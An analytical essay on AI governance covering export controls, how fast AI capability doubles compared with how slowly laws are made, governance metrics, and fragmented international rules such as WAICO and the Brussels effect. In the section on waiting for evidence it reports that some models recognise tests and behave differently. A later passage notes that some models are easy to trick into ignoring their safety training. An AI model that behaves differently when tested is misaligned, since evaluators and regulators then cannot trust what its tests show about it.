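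Dropping the Diffusion Rule left it unclear whether exporters needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. Officials settled the matter only on 31 May 2026, when they confirmed that a requirement from 2023 still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the number of chips shipped in the intervening year is not publicly known, and that data centres could keep using those they had. Because chips delivered while controls are lax keep working after the controls tighten, intermittent controls restrict access less than their average strictness would suggest.

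### How many states each task needs

| Who has to act | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Any one state | Setting rules for AI in its hospitals, workplaces and courts; protecting its own public systems |
| The United States alone | Holding back an American frontier model; cutting off foreign users of one |
| A handful of states | Controlling the chip supply; limiting frontier training; deciding which weights developers may publish; restraining military AI |
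| Nearly all states | Catching people who misuse downloaded models; repairing the software those people attack; limiting training once it is cheap |

Single states can handle more AI issues on their own than people imply when they call the technology borderless. Chesterman notes that AI mostly changes activities that already fall within some country's jurisdiction, unlike space travel, which opened up somewhere new.

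When a task needs only a handful of governments, which ones it needs depends on the task. Pax Silica's members and Taiwan could control most of the chip supply even if China objected, but a limit on frontier training would need either China's consent or a lead so large that its consent didn't matter. Kerry and colleagues argue that rules for military AI have to begin with the United States and China, because no wider consensus is possible until those two agree.

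Dangerous capabilities also become more widely available over time. American officials can hold back a new American model that is unusually good at hacking, as they did in the summer of 2026. But if downloadable models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, people everywhere will be able to get a comparable one within months, and no small group of governments can stop them all. Holding the model back therefore delays wider access by about half a year, which helps a hospital in Kenya only if someone warns it and it can repair its software in that time.

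## How fast AI and institutions move

Governments often take years to agree on major laws and treaties. How much this matters depends on how far AI advances in the meantime. One way to compare the two speeds is to count how many times a measure of AI capability doubles while an institution reaches a decision.

### What doubles every few months

The best-known official figure for the speed of AI progress is that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. It comes from research cited in the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts who describe the evidence for UN members without recommending policies. The report's central warning, published on 1 July 2026, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

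That research comes from METR, the non-profit that later examined Anthropic. METR has people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in programming, and records how long the people take. It then fits a curve relating that time to an agent's chance of success. The agent's "time horizon" is the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent. An agent with a horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. It may finish them in minutes, and it may still fail at some tasks that take a person ten minutes.

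The length of tasks that AI can complete is doubling faster than before. A chart that the panel adapted from Epoch AI shows it doubling every 6.6 months before October 2024 and every 4.6 months since. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest figure at 3.6 months and reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had projected only "several hours by 2027", according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*.

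A time horizon 40 times as long does not make a model 40 times as capable, let alone 40 times as dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

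The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more certain than the horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times, some of which METR had to estimate because nobody finished the task. A plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent.

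Both results concern test tasks, and ordinary work may differ. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks at which AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the projected horizon is 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. If the gap stayed at about 32 times, or five doublings, real work would lag the benchmarks by 20 to 35 months but improve at the same rate. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. If so, AI is improving more slowly at ordinary work than on benchmarks, though four months is a short time to judge a trend.

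AI lags more clearly on work that needs judgement. METR's November update included open-ended tasks, such as designing a new test for AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Twice as fast inside one company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also covered models the company had not released. A small team spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

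The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI's own contribution to the research accounts for about 80 per cent of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders cannot verify part of this.

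OpenAI's data also point to an acceleration. The company published scores for how well 13 of its models predict text from its own code, with lower scores being better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Better prediction does not translate directly into more useful or more dangerous work, and the steeper trend covers less than a year.

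Regulators who watch only released models might miss an acceleration in AI progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that progress could look steady across Anthropic's public models, apart from a single jump with Mythos. The acceleration becomes hard to dispute only when the company's internal models are included.

### Seven years for the EU AI Act

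The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it 38 months later, in June 2024. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that Parliament and the member governments added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal, so a law passed within a year would have lacked that chapter and soon needed amending.

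Most of the EU AI Act's duties did not take effect when it was adopted. Those for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards for companies to follow were not ready. Talks between Parliament and governments failed on 29 April 2026 but succeeded on 7 May, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. Those built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, more than seven years after the Commission first proposed the Act.

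In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the EU gave itself more time without fixing this.

The amendment also shows that the EU can legislate quickly. It went from proposal to law in eight months, under a deadline that nobody wanted to miss. From 2 December 2026, it also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU did not postpone everything. Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that the Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on 2 August 2026. The AI Act took years to make, but since that date officials have been able to use it against a dangerous model without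 new legislation.

### The arithmetic of delay

If a measure doubles every *d* months, then over a delay of *T* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*)

The EU took 38 months to adopt its Act. In that time, the measure would grow about 43-fold if it doubled every seven months (5.4 doublings), or about 720-fold if it doubled every four months (9.5 doublings). The table applies the same formula to other processes. The two older treaties had nothing to do with AI, so their figures show how much the measure would grow during a negotiation of the same length today.

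| Process | Start | End | Months | Growth at 7 months | Growth at 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I nuclear treaty | Talks open, June 1982 | Signature, July 1991 | 109 | 49,000 times | 160 million times |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Adoption, June 2024 | 38 | 43 times | 720 times |
| UN panel and dialogue | Promise, September 2024 (creation, August 2025) | First report and dialogue, July 2026 | 22 | 9 times | 45 times |
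| World AI Cooperation Organization, Shanghai | Announcement, July 2025 | Signature, July 2026 | 12 | 3 times | 8 times |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Formal talks open, December 1986 | Signature, September 1987 | 9 | 2.4 times | 4.8 times |
| Amendment of the EU AI Act | Proposal, November 2025 | In force, July 2026 | 8 | 2.2 times | 4 times |
| American review of frontier models | Executive order, June 2026 | Agencies' deadline, August 2026 | 2 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
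| American suspension of Fable 5 | Release, June 2026 | Commerce Department order, June 2026 | Under 1 | Under 1.1 times | Under 1.2 times |

The UN dates come from Onmanorama (2026), an Indian news site, and from the panel. The treaty times in the table cover only negotiations. Ratification took more than a year for the Montreal Protocol and more than three years for START I.

For the EU Act, 43 is a better estimate than 720, because the horizon was doubling every six or seven months for nearly all of that period. The 720 figure would apply to a similar law proposed today if the doubling time stayed at four months. The formula stops being useful at the START I figures. Multiplying a horizon of one working week by 49,000 gives nearly a thousand years of one person's work, and nobody could test an AI on tasks that long. Either the trend or the measure would fail long before the horizon reached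 that length.

The factor of 720 depends only on the ratio of *T*, the time it takes to pass a law, to *d*, the time it takes AI to improve by a given amount. Halving *T* therefore has the same effect as doubling *d*. Either would reduce the factor to its square root, about 27. This is the arithmetic behind trying to slow AI and speed up institutions at the same time.

Because the growth is exponential, a small error in the estimated doubling time leads to a large error in predicted growth over a long delay. If the true doubling time is 10 per cent longer than four months, the measure grows about 400-fold over 38 months. If it is 10 per cent shorter, the measure grows about 1,500-fold. The doubling time can also change during the delay. If it is seven months when a government proposes a law but falls to three and a half months halfway through a 38-month process, the measure grows about 280-fold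 (2 to the power of 19/7 + 19/3.5), although legislators who trusted the initial trend would have expected 43-fold growth.

### When the formula misleads

The formula overstates the gap for general rules. The law that made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake is much older than chatbots, and it would have applied equally to a chatbot 43 times better at programming. A duty to report serious incidents or prevent foreseeable harm becomes outdated just as slowly. Legislators can also change a bill before it passes, as they did after ChatGPT, so they spent part of the 38 months updating the text. And the effects of AI in hospitals or courts often arrive more slowly than the models improve, as Kapoor and colleagues argue.

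The formula understates the gap when a rule relies on a fixed numerical threshold. Suppose a bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the estimate MIRI uses. After 38 months, developers could match a model that once needed 10²⁵ FLOP with about 3 × 10²³, far below the threshold. If a capability needs twice the threshold when officials begin work, developers can bring it below the threshold in less than eight months. Even a twelve-month process, during which the time horizon grows only three to eight times, would therefore produce a rule that already misses the capability when it takes effect.

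The formula also leaves out how fast officials can use powers they already have, as they did when they suspended Fable 5. A quick process also does not guarantee an enforceable rule. The White House accord's first deadline falls three months after signature, but it carries no penalty.

### Waiting for evidence

Officials also need time to find out whether a danger is real. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers need evidence to make major decisions, but by the time they have it, it might be too late to act. Collingridge's dilemma was mainly about the difficulty of changing a technology that people have come to rely on. The panel adds that the evidence goes out of date. It cites a test in which AI agents beat human researchers at engineering tasks lasting up to two hours but did worse at eight-hour tasks. It warns that these results show the minimum AI can do now, because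 AI has improved since their publication.

The panel's own reports have the same problem. The next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, ten months after the first, and the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 in those months. The panel plans shorter briefs in between, which should help if governments read them.

Evidence is slow to arrive partly because of how models are tested. The panel writes that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Models get nearly perfect scores on more and more tests, which makes those tests useless for distinguishing a very capable model from an even better one. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes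 that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Even when evidence exists, secrecy can keep it from outsiders for months. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, where the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Outsiders learned this in November, and better science would not have shortened the delay.

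Whether to act before the evidence is clear depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose officials give a danger a 10 per cent chance of being real. A needless restriction would do 1 unit of harm, and waiting until it is too late to prevent a real disaster would do 20. Acting now does 0.9 units of harm on average (0.9 × 1) and waiting does 2 (0.1 × 20), so acting is better. If responding late would do only 5 units of harm, the average for waiting falls to 0.5, and waiting is better. People who fear extinction and people who fear stifling a useful technology can therefore agree on the 10 per cent and still disagree about what to do. The calculation also assumes that a restriction does the same harm whenever officials impose it, but one that they can easily lift does less.

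Legislators can avoid some of the delay by deciding in advance how they will respond to certain evidence. Anthropic's safety policy takes this approach to automated AI research. Its threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause (quoted in Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already passed this threshold. Anthropic said in an amended share-offering document of 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

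The case also shows how a trigger can fail. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models of mid-July. METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, the warning came almost four months late. A measurement with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 cannot settle whether the true figure is above 2. A law could require the precautions to start as soon as a company can no longer rule out having crossed the threshold. On METR's figures, they would already have started, since 2 lies well inside the interval. This rule would produce more false alarms, so it would suit precautions that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as extra outside testing.

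### How to tell whether governance keeps pace

Speed is only a proxy for what people want from governance. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how to evaluate regulation, distinguishes between a regulator's activity, compliance with its rules, and the outcomes that follow.

| Measure | Example for AI | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Laws passed, inspectors hired, models tested | Whether anyone behaves differently |
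| Compliance | Share of developers that report incidents on time | Whether the rule addresses the right danger |
| Outcomes | Intrusions by AI agents, money lost to AI-assisted fraud | Rare disasters, and other causes of a change |

Governance activity, such as passing laws, is the easiest to measure and the least informative. A count of laws would have included the EU's rules for high-risk AI in 2024, though companies will not have to follow them until December 2027, and might also include the amendment that postponed them. It would probably leave out the suspension of Fable 5, which needed no new law. Compliance is more informative, but it doesn't show whether rules achieve their purpose. Countries' compliance with the FATF's anti-money-laundering recommendations roughly doubled in ten years, without good evidence that criminals laundered less money.

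The public cares about outcomes, but they are a poor guide to the risk of rare catastrophes. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were the same every year, four years without one would be enough to reject, at the usual 95 per cent level, only annual chances above about 53 per cent, since 0.47⁴ is roughly 0.05. A few years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with an alarming risk, even before accounting for changes in the models. Aviation regulators address this problem by studying near misses, which are much more common than crashes. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep databases of AI incidents that could serve a similar purpose. However, a rise in reports might reflect more danger or better reporting, and researchers would need to know how many systems were in use to tell the two apart.

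The UN panel counts more than 40 types of existing governance instruments, from binding laws to companies' codes of ethics, and finds that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. Some have no means of measurement, and others record only inputs. Standard frameworks for judging a country's capacity likewise count inputs such as investments, training programmes and institutions. The panel warns that governance without effective measurement risks "becoming symbolic".

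AI companies also keep some useful numbers private. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic ended that part of the study before METR reached a conclusion. Knowing whether safety work is keeping up with capability would require that figure from every frontier developer.

Trackers could also record how long each step of a response takes. The Medicare case is unusual because the public knows how long OpenAI took to notice and report the breach, and how long the warning took to reach the prime minister's office. Governments could publish the same intervals for every serious incident, along with the time between a company's first internal use of a model and the first outside test of it. If the intervals shrank from year to year, people could see that governance was getting faster, regardless of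 how many new laws had passed.

The panel notes that human oversight of AI agents is still not a measurable requirement with clear expectations about who can intervene and whether they can undo the damage. Regulators could make it measurable through unannounced drills. They would tell a company that one of its agents appeared to be attacking a hospital, then time how long its staff took to find the agent, stop it and alert the hospital.

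## What fragmentation does

A company that offers a model in forty countries can face forty sets of rules, which regulators revise at different speeds and for different reasons. Critics of this fragmentation expect companies to drift towards the weakest rules or abandon the strictest markets. Its defenders expect governments to copy the rules that work, or large markets to lead others to adopt their higher standards. Only a few AI cases support each prediction.

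### How divided the rules are

In 2025 the political scientists Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg classified more than a hundred international institutions that deal with AI. They found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026). Many of these institutions therefore do similar work, and none has the authority to make another stop.

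In 2024 the UN counted which countries had joined seven leading AI initiatives. Only the G7 countries had joined all seven, but no other country could have, because one of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers. The count also left out the UN's own work, such as the recommendation on AI ethics that every member of UNESCO, its cultural and scientific agency, adopted in 2021. But it still matters that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none, because their governments had no part in several texts that richer countries now treat as generally agreed.

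The Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss-based database overseen by Fritz and Giardini, recorded more than 450 policy and enforcement developments aimed at AI providers in one year, around 2024. That total measures how active governments are, but not whether national rules conflict, since a country that copied its neighbour's law word for word would also add to it.

Fritz and Giardini compared 11 AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph. They identified 70 kinds of requirement, all serving principles that the OECD published in 2019 and 47 governments have endorsed. Governments that agreed on the principles still disagreed about which mattered most, how to pursue them and what to require. China devotes more than 30 per cent of its requirements to fairness, and the EU devotes 15 per cent. To make AI fairer, both have rules on discrimination and data protection, but China adds content moderation and the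 EU adds human oversight. Even the rules on discrimination differ. China tells providers of recommendation algorithms to prevent price discrimination, while the EU tells developers of high-risk systems to guard against bias in their training data.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Its purpose is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). A council will make decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. The three priorities listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* are providing training and technology to developing countries,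 matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work on AI; they do not include inspecting developers.

Any state can join. Eight more countries joined within weeks, and by November there were 38 founding members, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*. China was the first to ratify the agreement. The ministry's spokesman spoke of "getting the organization up and running", which suggests that it was not yet fully operating.

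SESEC's list of the first 37 members includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya. No G7 or EU country is on it, and the only European members apart from Russia are Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. A Chinese government-linked centre estimates that the 37 countries have nearly half the world's people. Based on ordinary population figures, the share is nearer 40 per cent, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

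India is the most notable absentee because, like China, Russia and Brazil, it belongs to the BRICS group of emerging economies. It had already joined the American-led Pax Silica. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests that security concerns and India's other alignments may explain why it stayed out, and warns that India could lose influence over future rules.

The United States may force other governments to make the same choice. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter, seen by Reuters in August, to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. The letter warned that joining China's framework would exclude them from the American coalition. Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Countries that belong to both camps can carry proposals and complaints between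 them, so if they all had to leave one, a loose regime complex could harden into two blocs.

Specialists disagree about what WAICO is for. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 describes it as a parallel institution that could make state control of information seem normal. He argues that it could do this without replacing existing bodies, because its members could promote China's approach inside them. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the think tank CEIAS, sees it mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. The early promises fit her description better. They include about 5,000 training places, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), and an AI system for weather warnings. But training officials could also spread Chinese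 methods, so the projects Blablová describes may still have the effect Caster predicts.

### Was there a gap to fill?

Guey and colleagues asked in June 2026 how WAICO would differ from what already existed. They coded 15 bodies and agreements on who may join, how developed their machinery is and which principles they stress. Each text got 0, ½ or 1 for its emphasis on each principle, and five of these marks make up an index of orientation:

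orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The formal structure score gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

| Body or agreement | Who may join | Orientation | Formal structure (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | A club | +2.0 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Any state | +1.5 | 1 |
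| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States with shared values | −1.0 | 4 |
| G7 code of conduct | States with shared values | −1.5 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | A region | −2.0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues found that no established body combined open membership, no test of political values, and an agenda centred on development. Only China's 2023 initiative combined all three, and it was a declaration without an organisation. None of the eight Western-led bodies in the sample made development a central aim. The researchers conclude that AI governance is acquiring a second centre.

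The gap is real but narrower than the chart implies. The index has three principles on one side and two on the other, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1. UNESCO's recommendation, which is open to any state, also scores +1. If it scored half a mark higher on sovereignty, the smallest step the scale allows, it would have the same score as China's 2023 initiative. Guey and colleagues have published all their scores, but they have not tested whether other coders would score the texts the same way. Four of the five researchers also work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

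WAICO did not yet exist, so they had to code it from announcements, which tend to overpromise. They predicted that its members would mostly be developing countries outside the Western-led bodies, that it would set no political conditions, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020 mostly by advanced economies. All three predictions proved correct a few weeks later. Of the 29 original signatories, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had joined the partnership. The predictions were fairly safe, since reports had already indicated which regions China was inviting. The low score for WAICO's formal structure is now out of date, because the founding agreement gives it at least a charter, a defined membership and provision for a secretariat.

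### Three meanings of "safety"

Governments can use the same words to mean different things. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) collected official texts on AI from the EU, the United States and China, dating from 2023 to 2025. They recorded which terms occurred within 15 words of each other more often than expected by chance, and drew the results as networks.

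| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms most closely tied to "safety" | Health, security | Robustness, reliability | Stability, testing |
| Terms at the centre of how the rules work | Conformity assessment, approved certifiers | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| What Guo and Zhang think each is governing | A product to certify | A system to improve | Social infrastructure to keep stable |

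They argue that the three governments are therefore regulating different things under the same name. On this view, better coordination or more goodwill would not be enough, because European and Chinese certificates do not certify the same thing.

The European and Chinese results have obvious linguistic causes. "Health and safety" is a stock phrase in European law, and the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The American result is weaker still. Its strongest associations, with "robustness" and "reliability", appear to rest on a single mention of each word. The analysis uses overlapping windows of 15 words, so a word that occurs once is counted 15 times, and the published count for each word is exactly 15. The American texts also include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Guo and Zhang caution that written policy may differ from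 what officials do.

They still identify a real problem for mutual recognition. If China approves a chatbot because it will not disturb public order, a European hospital learns little about whether the chatbot gives sound medical advice. But the problem is much smaller for tests of a specific hazard, because whether a model can help someone make a pathogen does not depend on what else a government means by "safety". Agreements to accept foreign tests should therefore name the hazard instead of using the word "safety".

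### Moving to weaker rules

Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, compares AI companies to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking further along the coast. In the university's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, he warns that a developer who finds one country's safety audits too burdensome may move to another, and that this could set off a race to the bottom. The warning combines two claims, that companies move to escape rules and that governments weaken their rules to attract or keep them, but he gives no example of either.

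The clearest case of AI developers going abroad to avoid a rule is the Chinese developers who rented restricted chips in other countries. This was regulatory arbitrage, but it did not start a race to the bottom. They were avoiding an export control rather than a safety standard, and the US government responded by extending the control.

There is less evidence that governments weaken AI rules to compete. The closest example is the EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk systems, which the European Commission presented partly as a way to help European businesses. But the technical standards were also late, and the same amendment added a ban on AI-made intimate images, which suggests the EU was not simply weakening its rules to compete.

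A little arithmetic shows where to expect a race. Suppose a country would gain *G* in jobs and taxes by relaxing a rule, that doing so would add *H* of expected harm worldwide, and that a share *s* of this harm would fall at home. If its government counts only domestic effects, it relaxes the rule when

*G* > *sH*

Suppose relaxing a rule on AI gains a country $100 million but causes $1 billion of harm worldwide. If the rule concerns hiring software, nearly all the harm falls on the country's own workers, so the country loses far more than it gains. If the rule concerns an agent that might break into computers anywhere, only 5 per cent of the harm may fall at home. The country then gains $100 million, loses $50 million and imposes $950 million of harm on everyone else. With these figures, a government that considers only its own country's gains and losses relaxes the rule whenever less than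 a tenth of the harm is domestic.

Two things limit the temptation for now. Frontier developers need chips, electricity and specialists that few places can offer, which makes it harder for them to move. A country can also apply its rules to any model sold there, wherever the developer is based. The EU's AI Act covers anyone who supplies a model to the European market, so a developer that moves from Paris to Dubai must still comply if it still supplies that market. But such rules don't cover a model that a company uses only internally, and they are hard to enforce against a foreign laboratory that gives its model away and has no business in Europe.

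### Exporting strict rules

Attaching rules to sales can even spread strict rules to other countries. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012. A company that wants to sell in a large, strict market sometimes finds it cheaper to follow the strict rule everywhere than to make two versions of its product. After the EU required phones to have USB-C charging ports, Apple put them in iPhones worldwide. Other governments may then copy a strict rule, partly because their own exporters already follow it.

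The Brussels effect depends on how much it costs to vary a product by country, and AI differs from phones in this respect. A developer trains a frontier model once, so requirements for training or for testing dangerous capabilities tend to apply to the model that everyone uses. But the developer can switch a feature off for European users with a few lines of code. The effect should therefore be strong for rules about how companies build models and weak for rules about what the finished product does.

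The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a reasonable test of whether one jurisdiction's rules protect people elsewhere. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, committing to assess severe risks from their most capable models and document how they would manage them. People in California and Kenya use the same models, so they benefit from any extra care the code produces. It is hard to tell how much it produces, because these companies had promised similar frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and had published some before the EU's duties began. Meta refused to sign and still sells in Europe, where the AI Act applies to it anyway.

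When one government copies another's law, the copy can also be less strict. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, places extra duties on risky uses, as the EU's does. But its maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, while the EU's law allows fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for the worst offences.

Blablová thinks China's standards could spread more through the models and infrastructure that countries adopt than through documents. Chatham House cites a count of nearly one billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model, just before the Shanghai conference that celebrated WAICO's founding. But people who download a model can retrain it and drop its developer's restrictions. Open weights may therefore make a country dependent on Chinese engineering without making it follow Chinese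 rules. They could still spread weak safeguards. Blablová cites studies finding that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into ignoring their safety training than comparable Western ones.

### Leaving a market

A company that can neither avoid a country's rule nor afford to follow it everywhere can stay out of that country. Fritz and Giardini fear that diverging rules will break up the world market in this way, and they cite several early cases. Meta withheld AI tools from the EU, Apple withheld AI features there, and OpenAI cut off China in 2024. Apple also removed generative AI apps from its Chinese store because of new rules there.

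Some of these cases look less severe in light of later events. Meta paused its plans in June 2024 after Ireland's privacy regulator objected to its use of Europeans' posts for training. It launched its assistant across the EU in March 2025, at first with fewer features. The delay of about nine months gave regulators time to question the company. Apple's features also reached European iPhones that spring.

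Only one of these cases, the removal of apps from Apple's Chinese store, followed directly from rules written for generative AI. In the EU, Meta's dispute was about privacy law and Apple's was about competition law, both of which the EU would have had without an AI Act. OpenAI had never officially offered its services in China, and it tightened its blocks amid growing rivalry between the US and Chinese governments. The true scale is unknown because nobody appears to keep a full count of withheld products, and companies have a reason to blame regulators for late launches.

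Small developers probably leave more often and more quietly. If complying with a market's rules costs €2 million, a company that expects to earn €100 million there will pay, but one that expects to earn €1 million will stay out. Customers then have fewer suppliers. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the companies that learn to navigate fragmented rules to shape AI's future. If so, companies that can afford lawyers in dozens of countries have an advantage, which is one of Marwala's complaints.

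### Copying before the results are in

The best hope for divided rules is that governments learn from one another, as Ostrom's followers expect. Governments do copy one another a lot. In December 2025 New York's governor signed a law on frontier developers modelled on California's SB 53, but it requires companies to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, where California usually allows 15 days.

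New York improved the text of California's SB 53 without knowing how the law would work in practice, because it did not take effect until January 2026. Seven months later, SB 53 failed to cover the attack on Hugging Face. Legislators who copy an untested rule may also copy its gaps, and when several places copy it, the rule looks better tested than it is.

Learning from results takes longer but can be very informative. New York City began enforcing its law on automated hiring tools in 2023. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published the required bias audit. The law largely lets employers decide whether their tools are covered, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. Any city considering a similar law can now see that it should define the covered tools more tightly. It is less clear whether other legislators have acted on the finding. Evidence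 of how laws work in practice is scarce for frontier AI, where there are fewer companies to observe and the most serious harms are rare.

Regulators can also make their rules easier to compare. Singapore and the United States have published a "crosswalk" that matches corresponding parts of their voluntary frameworks for testing AI and managing its risks. A company can use it to see which of its work counts toward both frameworks, and an official can see what the other country's framework includes that their own does not.

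### Harmless variety and dangerous gaps

Whether a difference between two countries' rules matters depends largely on who is hurt when the weaker rule fails. China's rule against price discrimination by algorithms is an example of a harmless difference. Shoppers in countries without such a rule may pay more, but nobody in China does. Those countries' governments can also watch how the Chinese rule works and adopt it later. The Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) similarly describes regional forums, representing 62 per cent of the world economy, that adapt shared safety aims to local needs.

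A country's AI rules can harm its own people even when they don't harm foreigners. Chinese rules on what a chatbot may say, for example, restrict Chinese users whatever other countries do. This is an objection to the content of the rules, not to fragmentation, and it would be stronger if a world body adopted them.

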